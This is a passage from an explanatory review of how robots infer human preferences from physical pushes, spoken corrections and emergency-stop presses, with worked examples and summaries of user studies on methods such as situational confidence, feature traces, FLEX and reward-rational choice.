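Here ξₖ is the path after push k and uₖ is the force of that push. The number δ sets how much the earlier paths count, and γ sets how heavily effort is penalized. The robot compares D(θ) with D\*(θ), the highest score that any sequence of n pushes could have achieved under the same weights. The probability of the person's pushes is roughly proportional to exp(D(θ) − D\*(θ)).

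Suppose the person's two pushes score 3.0 under weights that value the bag's shape, and the best possible pair scores 3.2. Under weights that ignore the shape, restoring it was wasted effort, so the pushes score 4.0 while the best possible pair scores 5.0. The likelihoods are proportional to 0.82 and 0.37. If the robot initially considered both sets of weights equally likely, it now gives 69% probability to the weights that value the shape. Even someone who cared about the shape couldn't have avoided deforming the bag briefly, so the method doesn't count the deformation heavily against those weights.

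Finding D\* is slow because the robot has to search over both the timing and the force of every push. Li and colleagues run this search before the task for a limited set of candidate weights, so the robot only has to score the actual pushes as the person makes them.

They tested the method with nine people who pushed two real arms carrying a grocery bag. The robot had to identify the right set of weights out of three:

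| How the robot read the corrections | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All the pushes as a sequence | 82% |
| Only the final path after all the pushes | 53% |
| Each push independently | 31% |

Treating the pushes as independent did no better than guessing. The final path was more useful, but the robot could learn from it only after the corrections were over. In a separate online test with fifteen people, learning from the final path alone worked about as well as learning from the sequence when there was one robot, but much worse when there were two. The advantage of sequences therefore seems to depend on the task. The grocery bag task suited them particularly well because people could not correct both arms at once.

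### Using less of the push, or adding words

The methods so far all use the size of a correction, but people can easily push too far. If an arm is ten centimetres too high, lowering it by thirty leaves it twenty centimetres too low, which is worse than before. As the robot gets closer to the right height, even a small push can overshoot. *Learning From Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2022) therefore ignores the size of each correction. It assumes only that a small enough step in the direction of the correction would improve the robot's motion.

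The robot starts with a region of possible weights large enough to contain the right ones. Each correction defines a boundary through the robot's current guess, and the robot discards every set of weights on the wrong side. The boundary goes through the current guess because the planned path is already the best one for those weights, so any tiny change to the path barely affects its score.

If a small downward push changes the features of the cup's path in the same proportions as before, the robot keeps the weights that satisfy

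0.30(θ₁ − 0.2) − 0.10(θ₂ − 0.5) > 0

where θ₁ is the weight on closeness and θ₂ the weight on uprightness. Both (0.35, 0.45) and (0.35, 0.5) satisfy this condition. So does (0.4, 0.9), which gives uprightness a much higher weight than before. The robot has concluded that the push was an improvement overall, without deciding whether the person wanted the tilt.

The robot's next guess is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region of possible weights. With r weights, each correction then removes at least 1/r of the region's volume, whatever the correction's exact direction. This guaranteed minimum is half with two weights but only a tenth with ten.

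This guarantee depends on the corrections pointing the right way. A correction in the wrong direction can make the robot permanently discard the true weights. Jin and colleagues suggest averaging several corrections before each cut, so that they have to point the right way only on average. Averaging may still fail if the person first tries to send the robot around the left of an obstacle and later around the right.

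Seventeen people from Purdue's College of Engineering tested the method by using a keyboard to correct a simulated robot arm and a simulated drone. The comparison method also used the size of each correction, which it measured by how long the person held down the key.

| Result | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, arm | 98% | 80% |
| Success rate, drone | 94% | 82% |
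| Corrections per successful round, arm | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Corrections per successful round, drone | 3.27 | 12.20 |

All four differences are statistically significant, and people needed less than a third as many corrections in both games. But judging how long to hold a key is quite different from judging how hard to push an arm, so people may have less trouble with the size of a physical correction than they had in the study. Also, a round counted as a success if the robot got past the obstacle or through the gate and reached its target, even if its weights were still wrong.

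One other person, who was new to the method, tried it on a real drone after practising in the simulator. After three corrections, the drone flew through a gate and reached its target.

A person can also explain a correction in words while making it, and *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. One call to a language model identifies the features that the words refer to. A second call estimates how much each weight should change, with a confidence for each estimate. Both calls also receive the changes in the features caused by the physical correction, so the model can interpret "stay away" based on what the correction moved the robot away from.

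The update for weight i is

θᵢ′ = θᵢ + (sᵢΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (sᵢ/vᵢ + 1)

where μᵢ is the change suggested by the words and sᵢ is its variance, which is small when the language model is confident. The variance vᵢ sets how freely the weight can change. It is large for features the person is talking about and very small for the rest.

Suppose someone pushes the cup down and says "closer to the table", and the words imply raising the closeness weight by 0.2. Let v be 0.5 for closeness and 0.005 for uprightness, and let s be 0.5 for both. The new weights are about 0.38 for closeness and 0.50 for uprightness. Compared with using the push alone, including the words makes the intended change to closeness larger and almost cancels the accidental change to uprightness. If the language model were very unsure how much to change the weights, s would be large and closeness would rise to about 0.35, as it would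 from the push alone.

In a simulated driving task with a traffic cone and a puddle, this method reduced the error in the learned weights from 0.59 to 0.08, compared with using physical corrections alone. The improvement was much smaller when fifteen non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voices:

| Input used for the update | Error |
|---|---|
| Steering only | 0.58 |
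| Words only | 0.57 |
| Steering and words | 0.46 |

The combination was significantly better than either alternative. Participants also preferred it overall and found it easier to understand than steering alone, but they didn't find it significantly easier to use or more predictable. Real speech was harder for the robot to interpret than the simulated phrases, because people said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't match any of its features directly. When one person told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it, the combined update kept the robot from learning the wrong preference. This is encouraging, but Abi Nader and colleagues didn't systematically test conflicts between words and actions.

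In an earlier pilot, twelve experts corrected a robot arm using a 3D mouse and speech. Adding speech to the mouse corrections reduced the error there too, but updating from speech alone worked about as well as updating from both. Recording, transcribing and interpreting each correction took roughly three to six seconds. That would be a long delay in the fifteen-second cup tasks from the 2017 Berkeley study, but the pilot's researchers expect faster models to bring it below a second.

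### What the methods assume about people

| Method | Assumption about the person | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time (Losey and colleagues) | They are trying to change one feature at any moment | 12 people pushing an arm |
| Uncertainty for each weight (Losey and O'Malley) | They aim for the best path, and their errors average out | None |
| Sequences (Li and colleagues) | Their pushes work together, without needless effort or needlessly bad paths along the way | 15 people online and 9 pushing two arms |
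| Direction only (Jin and colleagues) | On average, their corrections point towards an improvement | 17 people using a keyboard, and one correcting a real drone |
| Push and speech (Abi Nader and colleagues) | Their words help to show which features they mean and how those should change | 12 experts using a 3D mouse and 15 non-experts using a steering wheel |

Most of these studies tested whether a robot learned better with a particular method, which is only indirect evidence about how people correct robots. A method can do well even if its assumption is often wrong, as long as the alternative does worse. The grocery-bag study gives the most direct support for its assumption, because the robot's accuracy fell to chance when it treated each push separately. Abi Nader and colleagues also assume that the language model's confidence estimates are reasonably accurate, which they didn't test separately.

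When a person corrects a two-armed robot holding a grocery bag, pushing the first arm can squeeze the bag and make things worse until they correct the second arm. A robot that learns only from the direction of each push could take the first one as proof that the bag's shape matters little, and permanently rule out the weights that match what the person wants. Averaging the two pushes before updating might prevent this, but the robot would have to identify them as parts of the same correction.

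Only the one-at-a-time and grocery-bag studies had people put their hands on a robot arm. As in the 2017 Berkeley study, the researchers chose the goals in all of these experiments, so they didn't test people's private preferences. If people care about something that isn't on the robot's list of features, none of these methods can find the right explanation for the push.

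## What if the person cares about something the robot cannot represent?

Suppose a person pushes a robot arm sideways because it is about to carry a full cup over a laptop. The robot has features for closeness to the table and how upright the cup is, but none for laptops. The push also makes the arm dip slightly, changing the two features by 0.10 and −0.02. With the earlier weights of (0.2, 0.5) and α = 0.5, the all-at-once update gives (0.25, 0.49). The robot now carries the cup a little lower, but still over the laptop. Updating one feature at a time gives (0.25, 0.5), which leaves the weight on uprightness unchanged. But this update still treats the push as a correction about the table, and each further push away from the laptop adds to the error.

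Researchers call a robot's model misspecified when it can't express what the person wants or how the person behaves. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe a person who pushes a robot's arm away from their body and accidentally teaches it to move closer to the table. Designers can add more features to the model, but the researchers argue that, whatever the model, a person will eventually do something it can't explain.

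### Why it isn't enough to track uncertainty

Keeping a probability for every candidate θ helps when one of the candidates is right, but when they are all wrong, the robot can still become confident in one.

To see why, imagine that there are 100 distinguishable ways to push the arm, so somebody pushing at random would choose each with probability 0.01. The robot considers two preferences, and might assign these probabilities to two of the pushes:

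| Assumption about the person | Sideways push | Push straight down |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about the table and pushes reliably | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| Cares about uprightness and pushes reliably | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Cares about either one but pushes at random | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A robot with a fixed, high β uses only the first two rows. If it starts out undecided, a sideways push makes it 80% sure that the person cares about the table, because 0.002 is four times 0.0005. After three such pushes it is over 98% sure. Both explanations fit the pushes less well than random pushing does, but Bayesian updating only compares the candidates with one another, and their probabilities must add up to one.

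### Situational confidence

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot infer β along with θ. If b(θ, β) is the robot's belief before the push, its belief afterwards is

b′(θ, β) = P(u_h | θ, β)·b(θ, β) / Σ P(u_h | θ̄, β̄)·b(θ̄, β̄)

where the sum runs over every combination of θ̄ and β̄ (for continuous values it becomes an integral). The probability of the push comes from the same noisily rational model as before, now with β included:

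P(u_h | θ, β) ∝ exp(β(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖u_h‖²))

They call the inferred β the robot's situational confidence. A low β under every θ means that none of the robot's candidate objectives explains the push much better than chance. Doubling all the weights would change the predictions in much the same way as doubling β, so they only compare sets of weights with the same overall magnitude.

In the example, the robot can now use the third row of the table as well. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for the four combinations of preference and reliability. After the sideways push, it gives 89% probability to the low β, and its belief that the person cares about the table rises only from 50% to 53%. The robot still learns from a push that it can explain, such as a push straight down, which raises that belief to 90%.

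What the robot should do when β is low depends on the setting. If it is working with the person, such as carrying an object together, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it stop and ask what the person meant. If it is doing a task by itself near someone who occasionally intervenes, it could discard the push and carry on. It could also plan using its average belief over all values of β, which leaves its beliefs about θ unchanged if it is sure that β is 0.

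The joint update is too slow to run while someone is pushing. For physical corrections, the researchers therefore estimate β first, by comparing the person's force with the smallest force, u\*, that would have changed the robot's features in the same way:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of separate torques in the push, which is seven for a seven-joint arm. Suppose λ = 1 and the push has a squared size of 10. If the person was trying to lower the arm and pushed almost straight down, the smallest push that would have lowered it as much might have a squared size of 9, so β̂ is 3.5. If they pushed sideways and the arm dipped only a little, a much gentler downward push, with a squared size of, say, 2, would have lowered it as much, so β̂ is 0.44.

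The robot converts β̂ into a probability p that its features explain the push, and scales the usual update by it:

θ′ = θ + αp(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

With p = 0.1, the push away from the laptop raises the weight on closeness from 0.2 to 0.205 instead of 0.25. To make this conversion, the robot needs recordings of pushes whose purpose is already known. The size of the change in the features also affects p.

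### Do people's pushes reveal a missing feature?

Bobu and colleagues first tested the joint update on full demonstrations. Twelve people guided a seven-joint arm holding a coffee cup from a cupboard shelf down to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When participants had to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they had to keep the cup away from their own body, for which the robot had no feature, the robot spread its belief across all the candidate weights, with most of that belief on the lowest values of β.

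Two further tests went less well. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently learned to avoid the laptop. In the other test, participants had to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot had a feature for. The best path by that feature dropped to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot therefore couldn't clearly identify the right weights from a single demonstration, but it could after combining all twelve.

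For physical corrections, twelve other people pushed a robot arm once per run while it wasn't learning. The researchers could then calculate what β̂ would have been with different sets of features. It was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was trying to correct (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a feature the robot lacked still noticeably changed the features it did have, so a robot with a fixed β would have learned something false from them.

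In the main user study, twelve people corrected a robot arm while it learned. The arm carried a cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. For each problem, the robot could represent the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Everybody tried both learning methods without knowing how they worked. The table compares estimating β with keeping it fixed.

| Measure | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
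|---|---|---|
| Regret, measured by differences in features | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower (p = 0.001) |
| Distance the weights moved during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046). They didn't rate that method significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which makes sense because neither method could learn a preference the robot had no feature for.

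The study had twelve participants, so it could have been too small to detect a modest loss in learning on the tasks where the robot did have the feature. The researchers also calibrated the method on the same kind of arm, with corrections to features like those in the study. They couldn't yet automate this calibration, so a robot in a new home or with new features might judge pushes less accurately.

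### What if the robot ignores an important push?

A robot that discards the push away from the laptop avoids learning something false about the table, but it also keeps moving over the laptop. It may be most likely to discard a push when the correction is urgent, because someone who grabs the arm in a hurry may push inefficiently. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a person who doesn't behave as the noisily rational model predicts. The robot could therefore ignore people who push awkwardly even when it has the right feature.

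The researchers argue that a robot that learns less from a push it doesn't understand will at least not start doing other parts of the task wrongly. They don't claim that it can learn what the person wanted in these cases. In their 2018 paper, they call this approach a first step and say that ideally the robot would identify the missing feature and add it to its model. They also present discarding the correction as just one option, alongside asking the person or, in future work, switching to a more expressive set of objectives.

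This is a good defence against learning something false, but not a good reason to continue the task. If the robot is carrying coffee towards a laptop, asking the person takes a few seconds, while ignoring them could ruin the laptop. The robot could also stop moving without changing its weights. Missing features also affect whether a robot should obey a person at all, but that depends on more than how it learns.

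Situational confidence can also be too high. When a robot has many features, some combination of them will probably explain almost any single push. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. The robot would need many varied corrections before it could conclude that no single θ explains them all.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for help when its situational confidence is low. It requests feature traces, which are short movements from where the missing feature is strong to where it is weak. For the laptop, the person places the robot's hand above it and then moves the hand away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this at different heights and in different directions.

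A neural network φ learns the feature from these movements. Instead of asking for exact scores, the robot only assumes that the feature usually gets weaker along each trace. For two positions s and s′, the probability that the feature is stronger at s is

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This gives the robot a lot of data from little work. A trace with 39 positions, the average in the experiments, contains 741 pairs to compare. The network also learns to give all the starting points similar values, and to do the same for all the end points. The robot then adds the new feature with a weight of zero and goes back to the push it couldn't explain. If the push changed the laptop feature most, the robot now updates that feature's weight instead of the weight on closeness to the table.

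Someone familiar with the method taught six features to a real robot arm. The researchers tested each feature on 10,000 positions, many of them far from the traces. Most of the learned features closely matched the intended ones, and they generally improved with more traces. The hardest feature to learn penalised colliding with two objects and, less strongly, passing between them. The network also picked up accidental correlations when trained on positions and orientations together, so the reported results used one or the other.

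They then compared the method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which uses full demonstrations to train a neural network that scores the robot's raw state. With up to ten traces or demonstrations, the objectives learned from traces were closer to the correct ones in all three tasks. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) explains why demonstrations can be ambiguous. If someone moves a cup around a laptop, the robot might conclude that they like curved paths, or that they just wanted the cup upright.

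The user study took place online because of the pandemic. Twelve people used a cursor to drag a simulated arm, and each gave ten traces for each of three features. The features learned from these traces were much more accurate than random ones and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.0964), although the researchers expected some loss of quality. Combined with an expert's corrections, these features gave better objectives than deep inverse reinforcement learning did from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

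All twelve participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. After a real push, the person would have to work out what the robot was missing, which is easy for distance from a laptop but much harder for something like comfort. Ten traces are also a lot of work for somebody who expected one push to be enough. The 2022 paper extends the method to robots that start with no features, so people teach the features one at a time. The extended method usually worked better than deep inverse reinforcement learning, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

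Feature traces can be ambiguous in the same way as pushes, for instance when a cup stands next to the laptop. Ngui and colleagues propose that the person move the laptop instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. Since the arm's path never changes, only the moved object can explain the edit. With this feedback, one of their models learned a feature close to the correct one for the laptop, while the original feature-trace method still couldn't. They generated the edits themselves, so how easily other people would think to correct a robot this way is still unknown.

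They also tested a preference to avoid the laptop only when the robot is carrying an open cup. The original method learned the same feature for open and closed cups because it had no information about the cup's lid. Models given this information could learn the difference.

### Learning without a list of features

The neural network that Mehta and Losey use instead of a preset list gives every position a reward, and the robot adds up these rewards along a path. When a person corrects part of a movement, the network learns to score the correction above the robot's original movement and above slightly bent versions of the correction. For the original movement, ξ_r, and the correction, ξ_c, the loss is

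−log [exp(R(ξ_c)) / (exp(R(ξ_c)) + exp(R(ξ_r)))]

If the network scores the correction at 0.8 and the original at 0.3, it gives the correction a 62% chance of being better. Training widens the gap between the two scores. A second term widens the gap between the correction and the bent versions, which teaches the robot what is good about the correction as well as what was wrong with the original.

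Demonstrations and rankings use similar comparisons, so one network can learn from all three types of feedback. The robot trains three networks and averages their scores. To get more information, it shows the person two paths whose scores differ between networks. A trajectory optimiser uses the final scores to plan a movement, so the robot doesn't need to learn by trial and error next to a person.

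In one experiment, Mehta and Losey had simulated people give a real robot arm twenty inputs per task, mostly corrections. They compared their network with Jain and colleagues' method, which relies on preset features, and with Feature Expansive Reward Learning. The table shows how their network did by the end.

| What the robot knew at the start | Stay close to the table | Avoid the laptop | Keep the cup upright |
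|---|---|---|---|
| All the features | Similar to both | Similar to Jain and colleagues, worse than feature traces | Worse than both |
| Only distance to the goal | Similar to Jain and colleagues, better than feature traces | Better than both | Better than both |
| No features | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

Here "similar" means there was no significant difference. A good list of features is therefore still useful when the designer has anticipated the task, but the network works better for preferences that nobody planned for. When features were missing, the network outperformed the feature-trace method, even though that method received ten extra traces for each missing feature.

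Bobu and colleagues found that teaching features separately worked better than learning everything with one network, which seems to conflict with Mehta and Losey's result. But the network Bobu and colleagues compared against learned only from demonstrations, while Mehta and Losey's also learned from corrections. Each group was testing its own method, and Mehta and Losey made their comparison with simulated people, so the results don't show which approach would work better with the pushes and traces of real users.

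Mehta and Losey tested their network with fifteen people, five for each of three tasks, against three other methods that learn without preset features. Each participant gave six inputs per method, which for the network were two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. The network had significantly lower regret than all three alternatives when the robot had to stay away from the user, and lower regret than two of them on the other tasks. Participants also rated it the best learner. Some of the advantage may have come from the mix of feedback, since two of the alternatives learned from six demonstrations and the third from demonstrations and rankings.

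Because such a flexible model can learn almost anything, Mehta and Losey warn that they can't guarantee the arm won't learn to swing towards a person unless designers limit where and how fast it can move. Low situational confidence would also be a less useful warning here, since the network can explain nearly any correction. Disagreement between the three networks shows where the robot is uncertain, but all three could learn the same wrong explanation.

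### Getting features from a language model

A person who says "don't spill coffee on my laptop" has named the feature the robot is missing. Earlier work combined pushes with words to decide which known feature someone meant, but a language model can also write new features.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which edits the robot's list of features after each verbal correction. A language model first checks whether the current list covers the correction. If it doesn't, the model names a new feature and writes code to measure it. The model then checks for features that are too narrow, so that distance from the laptop might become distance from electronic devices. Finally, it removes features that it classifies as irrelevant. The robot learns the weight of each feature from demonstrations.

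The experiments measured reward on a scale from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best. In simple grid worlds, FLEX did better than methods that made only one kind of edit, and better than asking the language model to rewrite the whole list in one go:

| Method | A feature was missing | A feature was too narrow | Both, plus an irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
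| Only removes features from a long list | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Rewrites the whole list at once | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

With a simulated arm, it learned the correct objective after one or two corrections and kept performing well as the objects changed. The methods that could only add or only remove features got worse as corrections accumulated.

Twelve people then typed corrections for the simulated arm, five for each method. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than both methods that made only one kind of edit. FLEX also scored higher on task performance and on avoiding unintended consequences, but these differences were significant only against the method that just added features. The researchers also trained a robot offline on the participants' sentences and expert demonstrations from a real arm, and FLEX again learned the objective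 by the end of the sequence.

The participants typed their corrections instead of pushing the arm. A robot could combine the two by asking for a sentence whenever a push leaves it with low situational confidence, but the study didn't test this. FLEX also ignores what a sentence implies about the weights. If someone says "stay even further away from the laptop", distance from the laptop is already on the list of features, and the robot needs to give it more weight. The language model could also wrongly remove a feature the person cares about, which would leave the robot missing a feature again.

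*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses the related problem of objects the robot never saw during training. A language model infers the intent behind a person's demonstrations, and the robot uses that intent to match new situations to familiar ones. If the intent was to protect electronics, a phone should count as similar to a laptop even though they look different. Across four tabletop tasks and more than 50 unseen objects, this method picked the better of two options more often than comparing images or text descriptions directly, or using a language model without first inferring the intent.

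The robot received written descriptions of the objects, which could be wrong or incomplete in a real home. The language model might also infer an intent that is too broad or too narrow, and GIFT doesn't yet hold back when it is uncertain. Both systems depend on the model's common sense, which the FLEX researchers expect to work for widely shared preferences but not for personal or counterintuitive ones. For example, a language model can easily infer that coffee should stay away from a laptop, but it is much less likely to infer that someone wants the robot to avoid one particular chair because their cat sleeps there.

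## What does an emergency stop tell the robot?

An emergency stop doesn't show what would have been better, so the robot can learn only from when the person pressed the button and what it was doing at the time. Jeon and colleagues found that earlier work hadn't explained how a robot could learn an objective from so little information. Their framework, reward-rational choice, treats the press as a choice between stopping the robot and letting it continue.

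### Choice sets and groundings

To apply the framework, a designer has to specify a choice set and a grounding. The choice set contains the options the designer assumes the person chose from. The grounding maps each option to a robot trajectory, because the objective can score a trajectory but not a button press or a sentence.

| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Each trajectory stands for itself |
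| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Correction | Every way the person could have moved the arm at that moment | The planned path, bent smoothly to include the change |
| Spoken instruction | Every instruction the person could have given | Any trajectory that fits the instruction, all equally likely |
| Emergency stop | Press, or do nothing | Pressing: the path so far, then staying still. Doing nothing: the rest of the plan |

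In a comparison, the robot knows which options the person chose between because it showed them both. With a stop, it has to assume that the person considered letting it continue and decided not to.

The noisily rational model then gives the probability of a press:

P(press) = exp(β·R(halt)) / (exp(β·R(halt)) + exp(β·R(plan)))

Suppose β = 1 and halting is worth 0. The robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be harmless, in which case finishing it is worth +1, or harmful, in which case finishing it is worth −2. The person, who knows which it is, would act with these probabilities:

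| What the person does | Plan is harmless | Plan is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Presses stop | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Does nothing | 0.73 | 0.12 |

If the person presses, the probability of harm rises from 0.50 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. If they do nothing, it falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.73), or about 0.14.

The robot's belief changes more when the person doesn't press the stop button than when they do. A harmless plan is only slightly better than halting, so this rather unreliable person would stop it by mistake about a quarter of the time, but they would let a harmful plan continue much less often. A supervised robot can therefore learn from every moment that nobody stops it, as long as somebody is paying attention.

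### Why a correction usually says more

Suppose the robot knows that its plan is harmful, but not whether the person objects to the arm passing over a laptop or to its being too high. The plan is worth −2 under either explanation, so the person is equally likely to press stop. If the robot gave each explanation a 50% chance before the press, it still does afterward.

Now suppose the person can push the arm sideways, push it down or leave it alone. The push that fixes the problem makes the path worth +1, and the other options leave it at −2. With β = 1, someone who minds the laptop would push sideways 91% of the time, and someone who minds the height would do so 5% of the time. A sideways push therefore raises the probability that the laptop is the problem from 50% to 95%.

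The correction is more informative here because the two explanations predict different pushes. But the robot is also more likely to learn something unintended from a correction because, unlike a button press, a push has a direction and force that the robot can misinterpret.

A robot can learn more from a stop if it also considers when the person pressed the button. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) assume that the person sees the whole planned trajectory and picks the best point at which to end it. The choice set is then every possible stopping time, and each option is grounded in the part of the trajectory completed by then.

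Suppose a robot's route crosses an empty table, then passes a laptop, then passes a vase. The person objects to the robot passing one of the two objects, and the robot starts by giving each a 50% probability. The stretch they object to is worth −3, and each of the others is worth +1. If they stop the robot after the first stretch, the probability that they object to the laptop rises to 73%. If they stop it after the second, the probability that they object to the vase rises to 95%. If the person's only options were to stop the robot after the first stretch or do nothing, a stop wouldn't show which object they object to, because the finished route has the same total in both cases.

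This extra information depends on people reacting quickly. If someone objects to the laptop but presses the emergency stop one stretch late, the robot would assign a 95% probability to the vase being the problem.

### When the assumptions fail

In the first example, the robot treats the lack of a press as good evidence that its plan is harmless. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone is watching, the lack of a press lowers the probability of harm to 0.39 instead of 0.14. A press still raises it to 0.77, because only someone who was watching could have pressed. *DQN-TAMER* (2018), which describes a method for training agents with human feedback, includes people who respond late, sometimes fail to respond, and eventually leave. A robot that learns from stops needs to allow for this too, or it will become steadily more confident in a bad plan after its supervisor has left.

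Presses for unrelated reasons have the opposite effect. Suppose 20% of the time the person would press the button regardless of the robot's plan, perhaps because the phone is ringing. A press then raises the probability of harm to only 0.69, while not pressing still lowers it to 0.14. A person may also press because the robot is stuck rather than dangerous. The eight participants in *Q-OIL* (2026) tended to intervene when a simulated robot's progress stalled.

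A person may also press stop because they wrongly predict what the robot will do. Suppose a robot is moving its arm towards a laptop but plans to go around it. The person can't see the plan, so they press stop. The robot compares halting with its actual plan and may conclude that the person dislikes the detour, when a detour is what they wanted. For praise and punishment, Jeon and colleagues ground the negative response in the trajectory the person expected. A similar grounding would help with stops, although the robot would have to guess what the person expected. Showing them the planned path beforehand would be more reliable.

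People can be wrong about the effect of the button, too. Halting may be close to neutral for an arm bolted to a table, but a running humanoid that halts can fall over. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) point out that forcing a humanoid to stop upright can be worse than letting it fall in a controlled way. They trained a controller to stop a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, along with two estimators that predict whether stopping is still possible. If either estimator predicts that it isn't, the robot goes into a damping mode. The stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement, but became less reliable at around two to three metres per second.

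If the person knows that a stop will make the robot fall, pressing is stronger evidence that the plan is harmful. If a fall is worth −3, they would press 27% of the time for a harmful plan and 2% of the time for a harmless one, so a press raises the probability of harm to 0.94. If they expect the robot to stand still, the probability remains 0.77. The robot therefore has to interpret the press using the outcome the person expected, even if its own sensors indicate that it will fall.

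### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

Someone who panics may press stop when the plan is harmless. The robot can allow for this with a lower β, but it needs to know how much lower. Suppose a person stops a harmless plan by mistake:

| β the robot assumes | Probability of harm after the press |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 10 | More than 0.9999 |

With β = 10, a single mistake by the person almost completely convinces the robot of something false. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a poor choice, the probability the model assigns to that choice under the true objective falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Assuming too low a β is usually less harmful, because the robot only learns more cautiously. They recommend choosing a lower β when no good estimate is available.

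They also argue that each type of feedback should have its own β. Choosing between two paths on a screen is much easier than steering a robot with awkward controls, so the same person may be reliable when choosing but unreliable when steering. To estimate β, they give the person a known objective, ask for feedback that serves it, and choose the β that makes the person's responses most likely.

In simulations, a robot had to learn how much a person valued squares of different colours on a grid. When the simulated people were much less reliable than the usual default of β = 1 implies, fitting β helped the robot learn clearly better objectives from demonstrations, comparisons and stops. Demonstrations were the most informative feedback to request when people were very reliable, but comparisons were better when people were less reliable. This qualifies Jeon and colleagues' finding that a robot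 should start with demonstrations.

But β can't describe every kind of mistake, because the noisily rational model treats errors as random. Someone who presses stop whenever the arm moves fast makes the same error each time. Ghosal and colleagues also simulated short-sighted people, who gave too little weight to later rewards. Fitting β helped the robot learn from their demonstrations and comparisons, but with stops it made only a slight difference that wasn't statistically significant.

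The researchers then tested seven people, who gave demonstrations and comparisons but no stops. They deliberately made demonstrations difficult by having the dot that people steered keep sliding if they didn't press a key in time. Fitting β significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people already did well. It helped most clearly when the robot could choose whether to request a demonstration or a comparison (p = 0.0001).

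The case for fitting β to stops therefore rests on simulations. Calibrating β would also be harder outside the laboratory, because someone who presses a button calmly in practice may behave very differently when a robot arm swings towards their face.

### The choice of feedback as evidence

The simplest way for a robot to combine several kinds of feedback is to multiply their probabilities, each with its own β. This assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent once the objective is known. But a person who can both correct and stop the robot has to choose which to do, and Jeon and colleagues argue that this choice is also evidence about what the person wants.

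In a two-stage model, the person first chooses a type of feedback, favouring the type they expect to lead to better robot behaviour, and then chooses a response of that type. A separate parameter, β₀, measures how reliably the person makes the first choice.

In one example, a robot on a grid has lava between it and its goal. Reaching the goal is worth 2, and the robot thinks the penalty for each lava square is equally likely to be 3 or 1. Its plan crosses two lava squares, and the only possible correction still crosses one. If the person could only stop the robot or do nothing, a stop would raise the probability of the higher penalty to 66% with β = 1. If the person could also have corrected the path but stopped the robot instead, the probability would rise to 84% with β₀ = 1, because someone who thought lava was only mildly bad would probably have made the correction so that the robot could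 still reach the goal.

Jeon and colleagues tested this idea with simulated people on a similar grid. When every correction led through lava, a stop made the robot more confident that lava was bad. When the lava was elsewhere and the person chose to correct the robot instead of stopping it, the robot learned from that choice that reaching the goal mattered. Taking the choice of feedback into account lowered regret, especially when β₀ was high.

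The robot also did worse with this assumption when the simulated people chose between types of feedback at random. It treated their random choices as evidence of what they wanted, which made its beliefs and behaviour much worse. Jeon and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption for people who don't choose carefully. Real people may also press stop because it takes less effort than a correction, but the experiments didn't include this difference in effort.

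The robot also has to know which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes they saw both may conclude that they like flashy packaging. In simulations where the robot learned from demonstrations, some of these errors did no harm on average, but others taught it the opposite of what the person wanted. The worst cases occurred when the robot wrongly thought the best option was available to the person and also didn't know about some of the options they did have.

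The same problem can arise with a stop. In the lava example, if the person was across the room with a wireless stop button and couldn't reach the robot, the correct figure is 66%. A robot that assumes the person chose the stop over a correction will arrive at 84% instead.

### Can a robot learn from stops alone?

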